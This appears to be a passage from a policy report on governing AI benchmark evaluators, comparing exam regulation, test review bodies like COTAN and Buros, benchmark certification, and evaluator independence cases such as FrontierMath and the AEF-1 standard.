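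The Committee nevertheless rejected a single national board. It expected disruption, higher fees, less innovation and perhaps more political interference, and it thought some problems would remain, such as examiners writing textbooks for the syllabus they examined. It proposed that each subject should have one national syllabus, for which any board could set an exam. In their reply, which appears in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The administration of examinations for 15–19 year olds in England* (2012), ministers said that boards could still compete by setting easier papers, and proposed a single board for each core subject instead. They dropped that plan in 2013, but Ofqual did end seminars about specific qualifications.

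### How Ofqual compares the boards

Boards can't simply compare pass rates, because some have stronger candidates. *Inter board comparability*, an Ofqual report, describes how boards use pupils' earlier results to predict GCSE grades. Suppose that, in a reference year, 80% of pupils with good primary school results and 40% of the others reached grade 4 in mathematics. A board with three-quarters of its candidates in the first group should award grade 4 or above to 70% of them (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%), and a board with a quarter in that group should award it to 50%. If the second board awards it to 58%, it looks generous, even though 58% is lower than the first board's 70%.

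Senior examiners read scripts near the grade boundary that the prediction suggests, and can choose a different one. If the results then fall outside a set tolerance, the board has to justify them with evidence. Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and Level 3 Project outcome data* (2026) adds that the regulator looks for trends across subjects that lack strong evidence. The method seems to keep grades comparable between boards. When Ofqual checked 16 subjects from 2015 with a different statistical technique, most differences between boards were smaller than a fifth of a grade, according to OCR's *Ofqual explores inter-exam board comparability* (2016).

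But predictions assume that pupils with given primary school results will do as well as similar pupils did in the reference year, so they hide any real improvement or decline in secondary schools. To find such changes, Ofqual introduced the National Reference Test in 2017. A sample of pupils answers similar questions every year, and the results don't count towards their grades. In 2026 more than 13,500 pupils took part.

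In mathematics, the share of pupils at the level of grade 7 or above rose from 19.9% in 2017 to 23.9% in 2026, according to Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026). Only 1.3 points of that rise came after 2019. Scores tend to dip when a new exam is introduced and recover as teachers get used to it, so Ofqual waited for a sustained trend before telling the boards to lower the upper grade boundaries. In English, the share at grade 4 or above fell from 69.9% to 66.1%, but Ofqual has not adjusted grades because the fall is not yet a consistent trend. Pupils also reported trying less hard than in 2017, which Ofqual thinks explains part of the fall but not most of it.

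### Fines, and a failure by the regulator

Ofqual gained the power to fine exam boards in 2012 and took more than four years to use it. In *Ofqual's doing fine with record annual penalty haul*, Chowen (2026) counted £5.63 million in fines since then, including £2.52 million in the year to March 2026. The fines go to the Treasury, so Ofqual doesn't profit from imposing them.

In June 2026, Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 over IELTS, an English test that people take for visas and university entrance. A computer program that used no machine learning marked the listening and reading answers against a list written by human experts. Between August 2023 and September 2025 it marked 93,865 responses wrongly. Cambridge English had to correct 62,794 candidates' results in those parts of the test and 21,717 overall scores, nearly all of them upwards and by half a point on a scale from 0 to 9.

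Cambridge English found the fault only when it updated its error-monitoring system, and then reported it to Ofqual. Candidates took 7.7 million tests in those two years, so about 0.3% of tests led to a wrong overall score, and an error that rare hardly changes the average score. The fine was about 11 pence per test. Cambridge English also spent more than £6 million on corrections, compensation and prevention, which was probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

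Ofqual's own worst failure came in 2020, when the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Exam boards then adjusted the grades with a model Ofqual had developed. The MP Caroline Ansell told constituents that the model compared a school's proposed grades with its past results, allowing for the current pupils' earlier attainment. If the model gave a class of 20 two A*s, they went to the two highest-ranked pupils. A brilliant pupil at a school with no recent A*s was therefore unlikely to get one.

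The model was designed to keep national results close to those of earlier years, and it largely did. But a model can get the national totals right and still give many individuals the wrong grade. HEPI's *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* had warned before results day that the model might overrule as many as 30% of teachers' grades. For A-levels in England, the model lowered about 39%. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they had more small classes. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever these were higher. The share of A and A* grades then rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, so grades were no longer comparable with those of earlier years.

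Ofqual had designed the method that it would normally have scrutinised. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two independent experts in the spring, but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. Testing the model on past years could show how often it gave the right grade, but pupils also needed a workable way to appeal against a wrong grade.

### Truth in testing

The College Board, an association of colleges and schools, owns the SAT, and for decades the nonprofit Educational Testing Service (ETS) wrote and ran it. Neither has had a regulator like Ofqual. Their main outside oversight has come from New York's truth-in-testing law of 1979.

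The law gives a testing organisation 30 days after releasing results to file with the state the scored questions, the accepted answers and the rules for calculating scores (Justia, *Disclosure of Test Contents*, 2023). According to Education Week (1990), the organisation must also hand over its studies of validity and fairness, and test-takers can get the questions along with their own answers and the correct ones. The law exempts the unscored questions that testers use to equate one version of the test with another.

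ETS fought the bill and, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing Truth or Consequences*, mailed every state legislator more than 100 pages of arguments. The industry mainly objected that published questions can't be reused, so testers would have to write more of them, and New Yorkers would face higher costs, fewer test dates and the loss of some small tests.

Disclosure soon exposed an error. In 1981, after the College Board had begun to release its questions, a Florida teenager named Daniel Lowen challenged one on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. The question was how many faces remain exposed when someone glues a four-faced pyramid to a five-faced one along matching triangles. The correct answer is five, because the gluing hides two of the nine faces, and two pairs of the remaining seven line up and merge into single flat faces. ETS's experts had reviewed the question before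 the test but missed the merging, so the official answer was seven. ETS raised about 240,000 scores.

The industry was also partly right. The SAT survived, but New York had fewer test dates than other states, and Education Week reported in April 1990 that the College Board was suing to change that. A federal judge had ruled earlier that year that the law conflicted with copyright, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1991. The prediction about small tests was never fully checked. JTA's *New York State Law to Benefit College Bound Jewish Students* reports that the College Board threatened to stop offering some of these tests if it had to disclose their contents every three years, and the state changed the interval to eight. A later compromise, in the text published by LegalFix, exempted the SAT from most of the rules if the College Board disclosed four versions a year.

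Few states followed New York in passing a test disclosure law. Twenty-two had considered such laws by October 1981, when California became the second state to pass one, according to Heard (1981) in *California Adopts Disclosure Law for Standdardized Test*. Schaeffer called New York's law an anomaly in *Testimony of Robert Schaeffer Before the New York Senate Higher Education Committee*. He was testifying at a hearing on scanning errors that had lowered more than 4,000 scores on the October 2005 SAT. The College Board learned of the errors after two students asked for their answers to be marked by hand.

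### Accrediting professional examiners

American doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which two nonprofits run. State medical boards issue the licences, so the examiners don't decide on their own who may practise. In many other occupations, certification is voluntary, and certifying bodies can seek accreditation to show that their exams deserve trust. National accreditation bodies assess these certifying bodies against ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people. The United States also has the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, which grew out of a federally funded commission for health occupations in 1977 and later opened to all professions.

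Mountain Measurement's *A Review of the Newly Adopted NCCA Standards* points out that applicants must meet every NCCA standard, whereas the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are aspirational. Both call for much the same evidence, starting with a job analysis. Typically, practitioners list the job's tasks, and many more say in a survey how often they do each task and how much it matters. The answers determine how many questions the exam has on each topic.

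The applicant also has to defend its pass mark. Failing the bottom fifth each year would be hard to defend, because a strong group would lose competent people. In the common Angoff method, named after the ETS researcher William Angoff, each member of a panel estimates the probability that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. Adding up one panellist's estimates gives that person's pass mark, and the average over the panel is the proposed pass mark:

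pass mark = average over panellists of (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

If the estimates for 100 questions average 0.68, the pass mark is 68. If ten panellists' totals have a standard deviation of 5 marks, the standard error of their average is 5/√10, or 1.6 marks, so a different panel could easily have chosen 66 or 70.

The applicant must control access to the questions, have a procedure for suspected cheating, and let candidates appeal to people who took no part in the original decision. Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certifying body must manage the threat to impartiality from any training it offers, and it may not suggest that buying a particular course will make certification easier.

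Evidence that accreditation makes an exam better is harder to find. An assessor can confirm that a certifying body surveyed practitioners and convened a panel, but this does not show that the people who pass do better work. The accreditor also needs experts, most of whom work in the industry. NCCA lists commissioners from the testing companies Pearson VUE and Meazure Learning, alongside members who represent the public.

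### Which safeguards would suit AI evaluators?

Ofqual's comparison of boards has the best evidence behind it, and it would be easier to apply to AI because any number of evaluators can test the same unchanged model, whereas a pupil normally sits only one board's exam in a subject. If one evaluator consistently scored a set of old models higher than the others did on comparable tests, it would have to explain why, as a board must when its grades miss the prediction. A counterpart to the National Reference Test would be a small private test that no leaderboard reports, so that developers have little reason to prepare for it.

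The pyramid question is good evidence that outsiders should be able to see the items and the answer key. Evaluators could copy New York's compromise by publishing some used items on a fixed schedule and keeping the anchor items secret. Each disclosure would do more harm than it did in 1979, because developers can train a model on everything published, which is more than any student could study. Letting developers challenge individual marks would expose fewer items, but they will mostly challenge the marks that hurt them. Almost all the IELTS errors hurt candidates, but a grader that errs in developers' favour could go unchallenged for years.

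The 2011 scandal over the seminars shows the danger of mixing examining with test preparation, and is a warning about evaluators that help AI developers prepare. Scale AI and Mercor both run benchmarks and sell training data or expert labour to AI developers. A ban on selling the test items would not be enough, since an examiner can give away a great deal by hinting at what to practise. A stricter rule would bar anyone who has seen private items from working on training data until those items retire. The scandal doesn't establish how well such a ban would work.

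The evidence that fines work is weak. The recent increase in fines could mean that Ofqual has become stricter or that boards have become worse, and Cambridge English's fault went unnoticed for two years despite the threat of a penalty. Requiring evaluators to check their graders with seeded answers, report errors and correct published scores would address such faults more directly. Investigations also have to be independent. Patel (2026), in *Ofqual fines awarding body for allowing colleges to investigate themselves*, reports a £25,000 fine for an awarding body that let colleges accused of malpractice run their own inquiries. An evaluator that suspects a developer of training on its test would make the same mistake if it accepted the developer's own investigation.

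Job analysis suits benchmarks that support claims about an occupation. It could have exposed the gap between fixing software bugs and doing an engineer's job before anyone built the test. The Angoff method is a poorer fit because it requires a panel to picture a barely competent candidate. Experienced nurses can picture such a nurse, but a model may answer the hardest questions and fail an easy one, so a panel would have no familiar candidate to picture. The panel would do better to set separate minimum scores for the tasks on which a failure would do serious harm.

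Governments that run their own AI tests face the problem Ofqual had in 2020. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, both designs cyber ranges and reports the results. If a government also gave such an institute the power to accredit other evaluators, a separate body would need to examine the institute's own tests and be free to publish its findings.

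## Can a benchmark itself be certified?

Psychologists were reviewing one another's tests long before anyone proposed certifying an AI benchmark. In the 1930s American schools and colleges could choose from more than 4,000 standardised tests of traits such as intelligence and musical taste. According to Time, Oscar Buros, an education professor at Rutgers University, suspected that nine out of ten were unreliable, so he got 133 experts to rate them. This led to the first *Mental Measurements Yearbook* in 1938. The Buros Center for Testing still publishes the series, which contained more than 10,500 reviews by its 19th volume.

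A test qualifies for review if it is on sale, is new or recently revised, and comes with at least some data on its development, reliability or validity. A drawback of this rule is that tests with no published evidence are not reviewed. Usually two specialists review a test separately, in 1,000 to 1,600 words each. The Buros Center for Testing's *Reviewers Guide for the Mental Measurements Yearbook Series* requires them to keep the test items secret, use AI only for help with editing, and withdraw if they have a conflict of interest. Publishers may quote up to 50 words of a review, but only if the quotation fits the reviewer's overall opinion.

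The Dutch Committee on Tests and Testing, known as COTAN, is harsher about missing evidence. It looks for tests to review instead of waiting for publishers to submit them, though it can't review a test if the author refuses to hand over the materials. It rates each test "insufficient", "sufficient" or "good" on seven criteria: theoretical basis, materials, manual, norms (the reference scores that show whether a result is high or low), reliability, construct validity and criterion validity. *COTAN review system for evaluating test quality* (Evers, Lucassen and colleagues, 2009) explains that a test with no reliability data gets the same "insufficient" as one with bad data, because the burden of proof is on the test's author. COTAN adds a note giving the reason, so that users can give a promising new test the benefit of the doubt.

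Two anonymous experts rate each test independently. They never rate their own tests or those of a colleague or competitor. If they disagree, they discuss the ratings until they agree, sometimes with a third expert's help. The test's author can then reply, which changes the outcome in fewer than 5% of cases, according to *The Dutch review process for evaluating the quality of psychological tests* (Evers, Sijtsma and colleagues, 2010).

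The standard depends on what the test is for. For important decisions, such as hiring, COTAN counts a reliability below 0.80 as insufficient. For less important ones, the limit is 0.70, so a test with a reliability of 0.75 is good enough only for the less important decisions. COTAN concedes that no decisive scientific argument supports these exact limits, but they ensure that reviewers treat all tests alike.

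Norms also expire. After 15 years COTAN adds a warning that they are out of date, and after 20 it lowers the rating to "insufficient", unless the author provides data showing that scores have not shifted.

### Did publishing poor ratings improve the tests?

The average rating of Dutch tests, on a scale from 1 (insufficient) to 3 (good), rose from 1.84 in 1982 to 2.03 in 2009, and the share of tests with insufficient reliability fell from 46% to 32%. An earlier analysis of the ratings found that the improvement came much more from new tests replacing old ones than from publishers revising poorly rated tests.

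Criterion validity, the evidence that scores predict anything outside the test, did not improve. COTAN rated this evidence insufficient for 67% of tests in 2000 and 59% in 2009. But in 2009 it exempted 12% of tests because they were not meant to predict anything, and among the rest the share was still about two-thirds. The usual reason was that nobody had done the research, which is expensive, and bad publicity apparently wasn't enough to make publishers pay for it.

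It is also unclear how much of the overall improvement COTAN caused. Computers and statistical software improved over the same years, and Evers and colleagues, who were all committee members, write only that its efforts "may have contributed".

Some ratings now have legal force. Dutch schools that apply for extra learning support or practical education for a pupil may use only tests on a government list. The new list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), includes tests that schools may use only once COTAN or a government examinations board has rated every relevant part at least sufficient. But a regulator that requires approved tests has to approve some, even when the evidence is thin. The government extended the 15-year limit on norms for one intelligence test because some groups of pupils had too few alternatives, and it set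 aside the lack of evidence on criterion validity for two others.

Other countries have followed the Dutch example. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations based its model for reviewing tests on Dutch, Spanish and British criteria (EFPA, 2025). *The internationalization of test reviewing* (2012) compared five review systems and found that they differed in most of their procedures but reviewed broadly the same qualities.

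### Checklists and reviews for AI benchmarks

AI researchers began by assessing benchmarks against checklists. BetterBench, which Anka Reuel and colleagues published in 2024, listed 46 good practices for benchmarks, from design to retirement, and scored 24 benchmarks against them. Most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce.

The checklist from Bean and colleagues concentrates on validity. Its eight parts cover defining the ability being tested, measuring only that ability, choosing representative items, explaining any reuse of old data, preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically, analysing errors and justifying the benchmark's validity. Developers would publish their answers, with a reason for every checklist item they skipped.

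Bean and colleagues tried it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GSM8K did well on some parts, since its developers wrote new problems and reported results over several runs. But the developers had not analysed the models' errors. Bean and colleagues also recommended adding a canary string and some private items. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but wanted a clearer account of what it shows about logical reasoning in general.

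Zhu, Jin and colleagues built a checklist for agent benchmarks around their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. This is good evidence that a checklist can find real faults, at least when the people using it are looking hard for them, but developers have less reason to look hard for faults in their own benchmarks.

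Outside review of AI benchmarks is newer. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, summarises each candidate on a benchmark card, a standard description. A language model helps to check the candidates against six criteria, and people review its work. Candidates that pass must then be reproduced independently. This resembles COTAN's process, but one criterion is whether the benchmark adds something to the collection, so a good benchmark can be rejected. *BenchBrowser* (2026) leaves the judgement to users. They describe what they want a model to do, and the tool finds relevant test items so that they can see whether a benchmark covers it.

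Others have tried to control how developers take the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published 12,000 practice prompts for its safety benchmark AILuminate and kept another 12,000 hidden for official grades. PeerBench, a 2025 proposal by Zerui Cheng and colleagues, would test models under supervision in a sealed environment and regularly replace old items with new ones. A public register would be a useful addition, because developers who had to register each official attempt before it began could not quietly drop the bad results.

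Reviewers of benchmarks can also make mistakes. Some check a benchmark by rewording its items and seeing whether the scores change. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that software bugs can produce the conclusions of such audits without showing in the reported numbers. For example, if a bug sends models the original wording every time, the scores will hardly move and the benchmark will look robust. A reviewer can guard against this by first running the audit on a benchmark with a known fault.

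### Should evaluators have to release item-level results?

A reviewer can do little with an average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish each item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and its score, wherever law and ethics allow. In one of its examples, models released after June 2024 score higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, than models from before November 2023 did on MMLU itself. The averages can't show whether the newer models are more capable or trained on the items.

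The main drawback is that published items can end up in training data. According to the paper, this risk is manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated claims, but that depends on how much is released. An evaluator could publish which items each model passed without publishing the items themselves. Outsiders could then calculate margins of error for paired comparisons between models and find items that strong models fail more often than weak ones, but they couldn't tell whether the wording was to blame. The models' responses would also have to stay private, since they often repeat the question.

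COTAN sends test materials to reviewers in strict secrecy and publishes only a description, the ratings and the reviewers' comments. A benchmark could combine this with delayed release. If the Remote Labor Index published a fifth of its projects each year, it would need about 48 new ones annually to replace them. The original team bought 550 projects and could use fewer than 240, so it might have to buy at least 110 a year, for about $4,500. The larger expense would be the staff time to check the new projects and rerun old models on them. That seems affordable for a well-funded benchmark, but perhaps not for a university group.

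So the public could reasonably demand item-by-item results immediately, and the items themselves as each is retired from use. Releasing everything immediately makes more sense for benchmarks that are already public.

### Certifying a use

The biggest difficulty is that validity applies to a particular use of a score. The Buros guide therefore tells reviewers not to call a test itself valid. In *A Valedictory*, a talk published by the National Academies Press, Cronbach recalled that an ethics committee had suggested a general seal of approval for good tests. The committee of American psychologists he chaired, which wrote the first standards for tests in 1954, rejected the idea because every test has many possible uses and a seal could not separate sound uses from the rest.

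A certificate can avoid this problem by naming the use for which the test is approved. The US government already approves some tests this way. Adult education programmes that report to a national system have to show how much their students have learned, and the Secretary of Education decides which tests are suitable for that purpose under the rules in eCFR's *Measuring Educational Gain in the National Reporting System for Adult Education* (2008).

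The publisher has to show which required skills the test covers and which it leaves out, how consistently it places students at the right level, and that gains reflect learning, not just practice with the test. The publisher also needs at least two secure versions of equal difficulty, or an adaptive test that rarely repeats items. Testing experts advise the Secretary, who publishes a list of the approved tests and the levels each can measure. Approval normally lasts seven years, according to FindLaw (2025), but the Secretary can revoke it if the publisher's information was inaccurate or the test has changed substantially.

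### A certificate for the Remote Labor Index

For an AI benchmark, the certificate would also have to name the systems and the harness, because evidence from one combination may not apply to another. A certificate for the Remote Labor Index might read:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | The score estimates how often an AI agent completes self-contained digital freelance projects, of the kinds in the test, to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. |
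| Uses not covered | Estimating how much of all remote work AI can do, forecasting employment, or choosing an agent for one trade. |
| Systems | General-purpose agents that can operate a desktop computer, and whose developers confirm in writing that they did not train on the private projects. |
| Items | All 230 private projects. A project that the agent does not attempt counts as a failure. |
| Harness | The July 2026 version, with a critic agent, up to 24 hours and $50 per project. Scores with other settings need a separate label. |
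| Grading | The majority verdict of three people who do not know which system did the work. |
| Reporting | A 95% margin of error for each score, and paired tests for comparisons. |
| Expiry | Twelve months after issue. |

The certificate excludes scores for single trades because the benchmark has only about ten projects per category (230 projects in 23 categories), so such a score could have a margin of error of 30 points either way. It also excludes employment forecasts because, under COTAN's rule, the benchmark would be insufficient for that use until someone showed that its scores predict what happens to jobs. It requires human graders because the AI grader passed far too much of the newer models' work.

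Twelve months is shorter than the seven years for adult education tests, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. Evidence about agents that fail nearly every task may not apply to agents that pass almost half.

Some problems need action before a certificate expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, uses the term "live certification" for a certificate that remains valid only while its assumptions hold. The certifier could suspend the certificate while investigating a problem, and withdraw it if nobody can fix the problem.

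Leakage is the most obvious ground for suspending a certificate. Suppose 12 of the 230 projects leak and a model's success rate on them rises from 40% to 95%. Its total score would rise by nearly 3 points, which is less than the margin of error but enough to change a close ranking. The certifier could remove a few leaked projects and suspend the certificate if more than 5% had leaked. Testing the model on new projects would be a weak check unless there were many of them. With 60 new projects and a score of about 40%, a drop would have to be at least roughly 14 points to be statistically significant.

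The second ground is scoring faults. A score of 41.3% is 95 passes out of 230. If a recheck overturned 5% of those passes, the score would fall by about 2 points, and the certifier might reasonably set its limit there. The certifier should also recheck a sample of the failures, since graders can reject good work.

Saturation is harder to define because clients and graders reject some professionals' work too, so nobody should expect a score of 100%. Before issuing the certificate, the certifier could hire other freelancers to do a sample of the projects and have the graders mark their work blind. If 80% passed, agents scoring close to 80% would be about as good as the professionals by this measure, and the benchmark would no longer be much help in telling which agent was best.

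### Would approval do more harm than good?

One objection is that approval would freeze methods. Cronbach worried that certifying a test for one use would suggest that nobody should try it for others. He also doubted that anyone could write standards definite enough to enforce but general enough to cover even one subject. COTAN had a similar problem because its rules assumed paper tests and classical statistics. When publishers began to use newer methods, they didn't know what evidence to provide until COTAN revised the rules in 2009.

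A certifier can reduce the problem by specifying what an applicant must show and leaving the method open. It should also allow corrections. Under the American rules, a test can lose its approval if the number of items changes, which would discourage a benchmark developer from removing faulty items. The developer could instead rerun a few old models on the corrected version and report how much their scores changed. Developers of uncertified benchmarks could still publish results, but this would matter less if governments and large buyers accepted only certified scores, so the objection is strongest against compulsory approval.

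Approval may also favour incumbents. Branford and Kraft argue that the rewards of benchmarking increasingly go to powerful, industry-funded laboratories, and cite research showing that mostly elite Western institutions created the popular benchmarks in one sample. Expensive evidence requirements could keep smaller groups out. This would be a serious loss if AI followed the Dutch pattern, where new tests contributed most to the rise in quality. A certifier could offer a provisional certificate for a narrow claim and, like COTAN, distinguish missing evidence from bad evidence. Shared archives of item-level results would also spare small groups the cost of running hundreds of models. They would still need money for human graders and trials in real workplaces. Evers and colleagues suggest that test makers pool their efforts on such research.

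The objection about training to the approved test is the hardest to answer, because a certificate makes a high score more valuable. Keeping test items private helps, but Bean and colleagues point out that methods can overfit to a popular benchmark even if no items leak, because developers keep whatever raises the score. A certifier could approve several benchmarks for the same claim and choose one at random after the developer has submitted its model. Developers would gain less by preparing for any single test. This works only if the benchmarks measure the same thing. Refusal benchmarks often rank models quite differently, so a developer could pass or fail depending on which one the certifier drew.

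## How can evaluators be independent of the companies they assess?

Even a sound benchmark can mislead if the evaluator that runs it has reason to please the developer. Independence depends both on whether the developer influences the findings and on whether outsiders have good reason to suspect that it does. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff list every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the full list would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to METR and similar groups and doubts that they pass.

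### How a company can influence an evaluator

An evaluator that charges the company it assesses may lose a client by publishing a bad result. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should nevertheless receive fair pay for their work. METR relies on donations, but AI companies give it free access and tokens, the units of text they charge customers for. Gyges, a harsh critic, thinks METR could resell the tokens for many millions of dollars, though he is sure it never would (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). METR can't pay salaries with free tokens, but losing them would make its research more expensive.

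A company can also invest in an evaluator. In April 2025 Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors, so Anthropic may own part of a company that assesses its competitor.

The influence of donors is harder to judge. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. These figures count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they leave out any gifts from former employees and outside investors. Some money also passes through intermediaries. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects the money was always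 meant for METR but admits he can't prove it.

Such donors could push evaluators in either direction. Someone with shares in Anthropic gains from a reassuring report, but many of these donors give because they fear AI, and they may find an alarming report more persuasive. They may have more influence over which risks evaluators study than over what the evaluators conclude. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people.

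Hiring can also tie evaluators to AI companies, because the companies recruit from the small group of people who can evaluate their models. METR disclosed that an evaluator on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. People move in the other direction too, as when a former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that assessed OpenAI and other companies.

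The best-documented way companies influence evaluators is through the evaluators' need for future access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected the study's design and some judgement calls, such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim, but only if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also let companies withdraw without disclosure before they approved the use of their private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

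Finally, a company may control what the evaluator publishes. That control, along with the company's funding and its access to the test items, caused the controversy over FrontierMath.

### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. The first version of its paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then updated the paper to disclose OpenAI's support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

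In January 2025 an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to the post, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For that set, OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

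Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It had asked for this before the November announcement but received it only shortly before o3 was announced. However, it conceded that the agreement had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that it should have pushed harder for transparency from the start.

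OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. A developer that keeps such a promise can still benefit from seeing a test, by choosing the settings that work best on those problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until testing o3 on the holdout set. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

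The holdout set was a useful safeguard, but it was too small to reveal a modest advantage from seeing the problems. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems that OpenAI could study, it would have to score about 12% or lower on the other 50 for the difference to be statistically significant.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to proactively disclose both to the public. It continued to accept industry funding, and OpenAI commissioned a further set of harder problems.

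### What AEF-1 requires, and what it misses

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has tried to turn such lessons into a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, were early adopters. Its main clauses on independence are as follows:

- Clause 2.2 requires that the developer of the system under test did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
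- Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce wrote its policy to meet this clause. The policy bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant.
- Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Specific prompts follow. One, 2.4(3), covers equity stakes, including those held by a competitor of the developer. Another, 2.4(5), asks whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor.

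People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

His strongest criticism concerns jobs. Because the prompt says "simultaneously", it doesn't cover an evaluator who left the developer last month or expects to join it next month. METR could therefore truthfully answer "No" in its assessment of Anthropic, even though one evaluator was in talks about a job. The general wording of clause 2.4 seems to cover job talks, and METR disclosed them elsewhere in the same report. But the general wording doesn't always lead to disclosure. According to Bak-Coleman, the AEF-1 checklist in METR's earlier report did not mention a team member who had recently left OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing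 interests from the previous 48 months.

He is also right that clause 2.2 does not bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI, and the evaluator would only have to disclose the equity stake. His example is Goodfire, though he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. American heart associations have a stricter rule for panels that write medical guidelines. A member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote.

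Another criticism is that the standard is too lax about relatives, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it. No specific prompt in the checklist covers this case, although the general duty to disclose might. He also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce partly addresses this by publishing figures for gifts from developers' employees, and other evaluators could do the same.

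His final criticism is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as a reward. This is true, but rewording AEF-1 wouldn't help much, because an evaluator that discloses its hope of being invited back, as METR in effect did, still has an incentive to please the company. Removing that incentive requires someone other than the company to decide who gets access.

### The letter of September 2026

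In September 2026 several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside evaluators with access similar to that of a developer's own employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several organisations that could win such work.

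The signatories set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them in a way that depends on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a limited time.
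4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to keep after an unflattering report.
5. They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The first condition allows ordinary fees, so an evaluator could still worry about losing a client. The fourth is meant to address this, but the signatories don't say who would provide the funding. The third permits large redactions, because intellectual property covers much of what a frontier laboratory knows.

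### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding evaluators is an attempt to solve a problem with ordinary outside tests, which often cover only the finished model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before then. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't see by testing the model.

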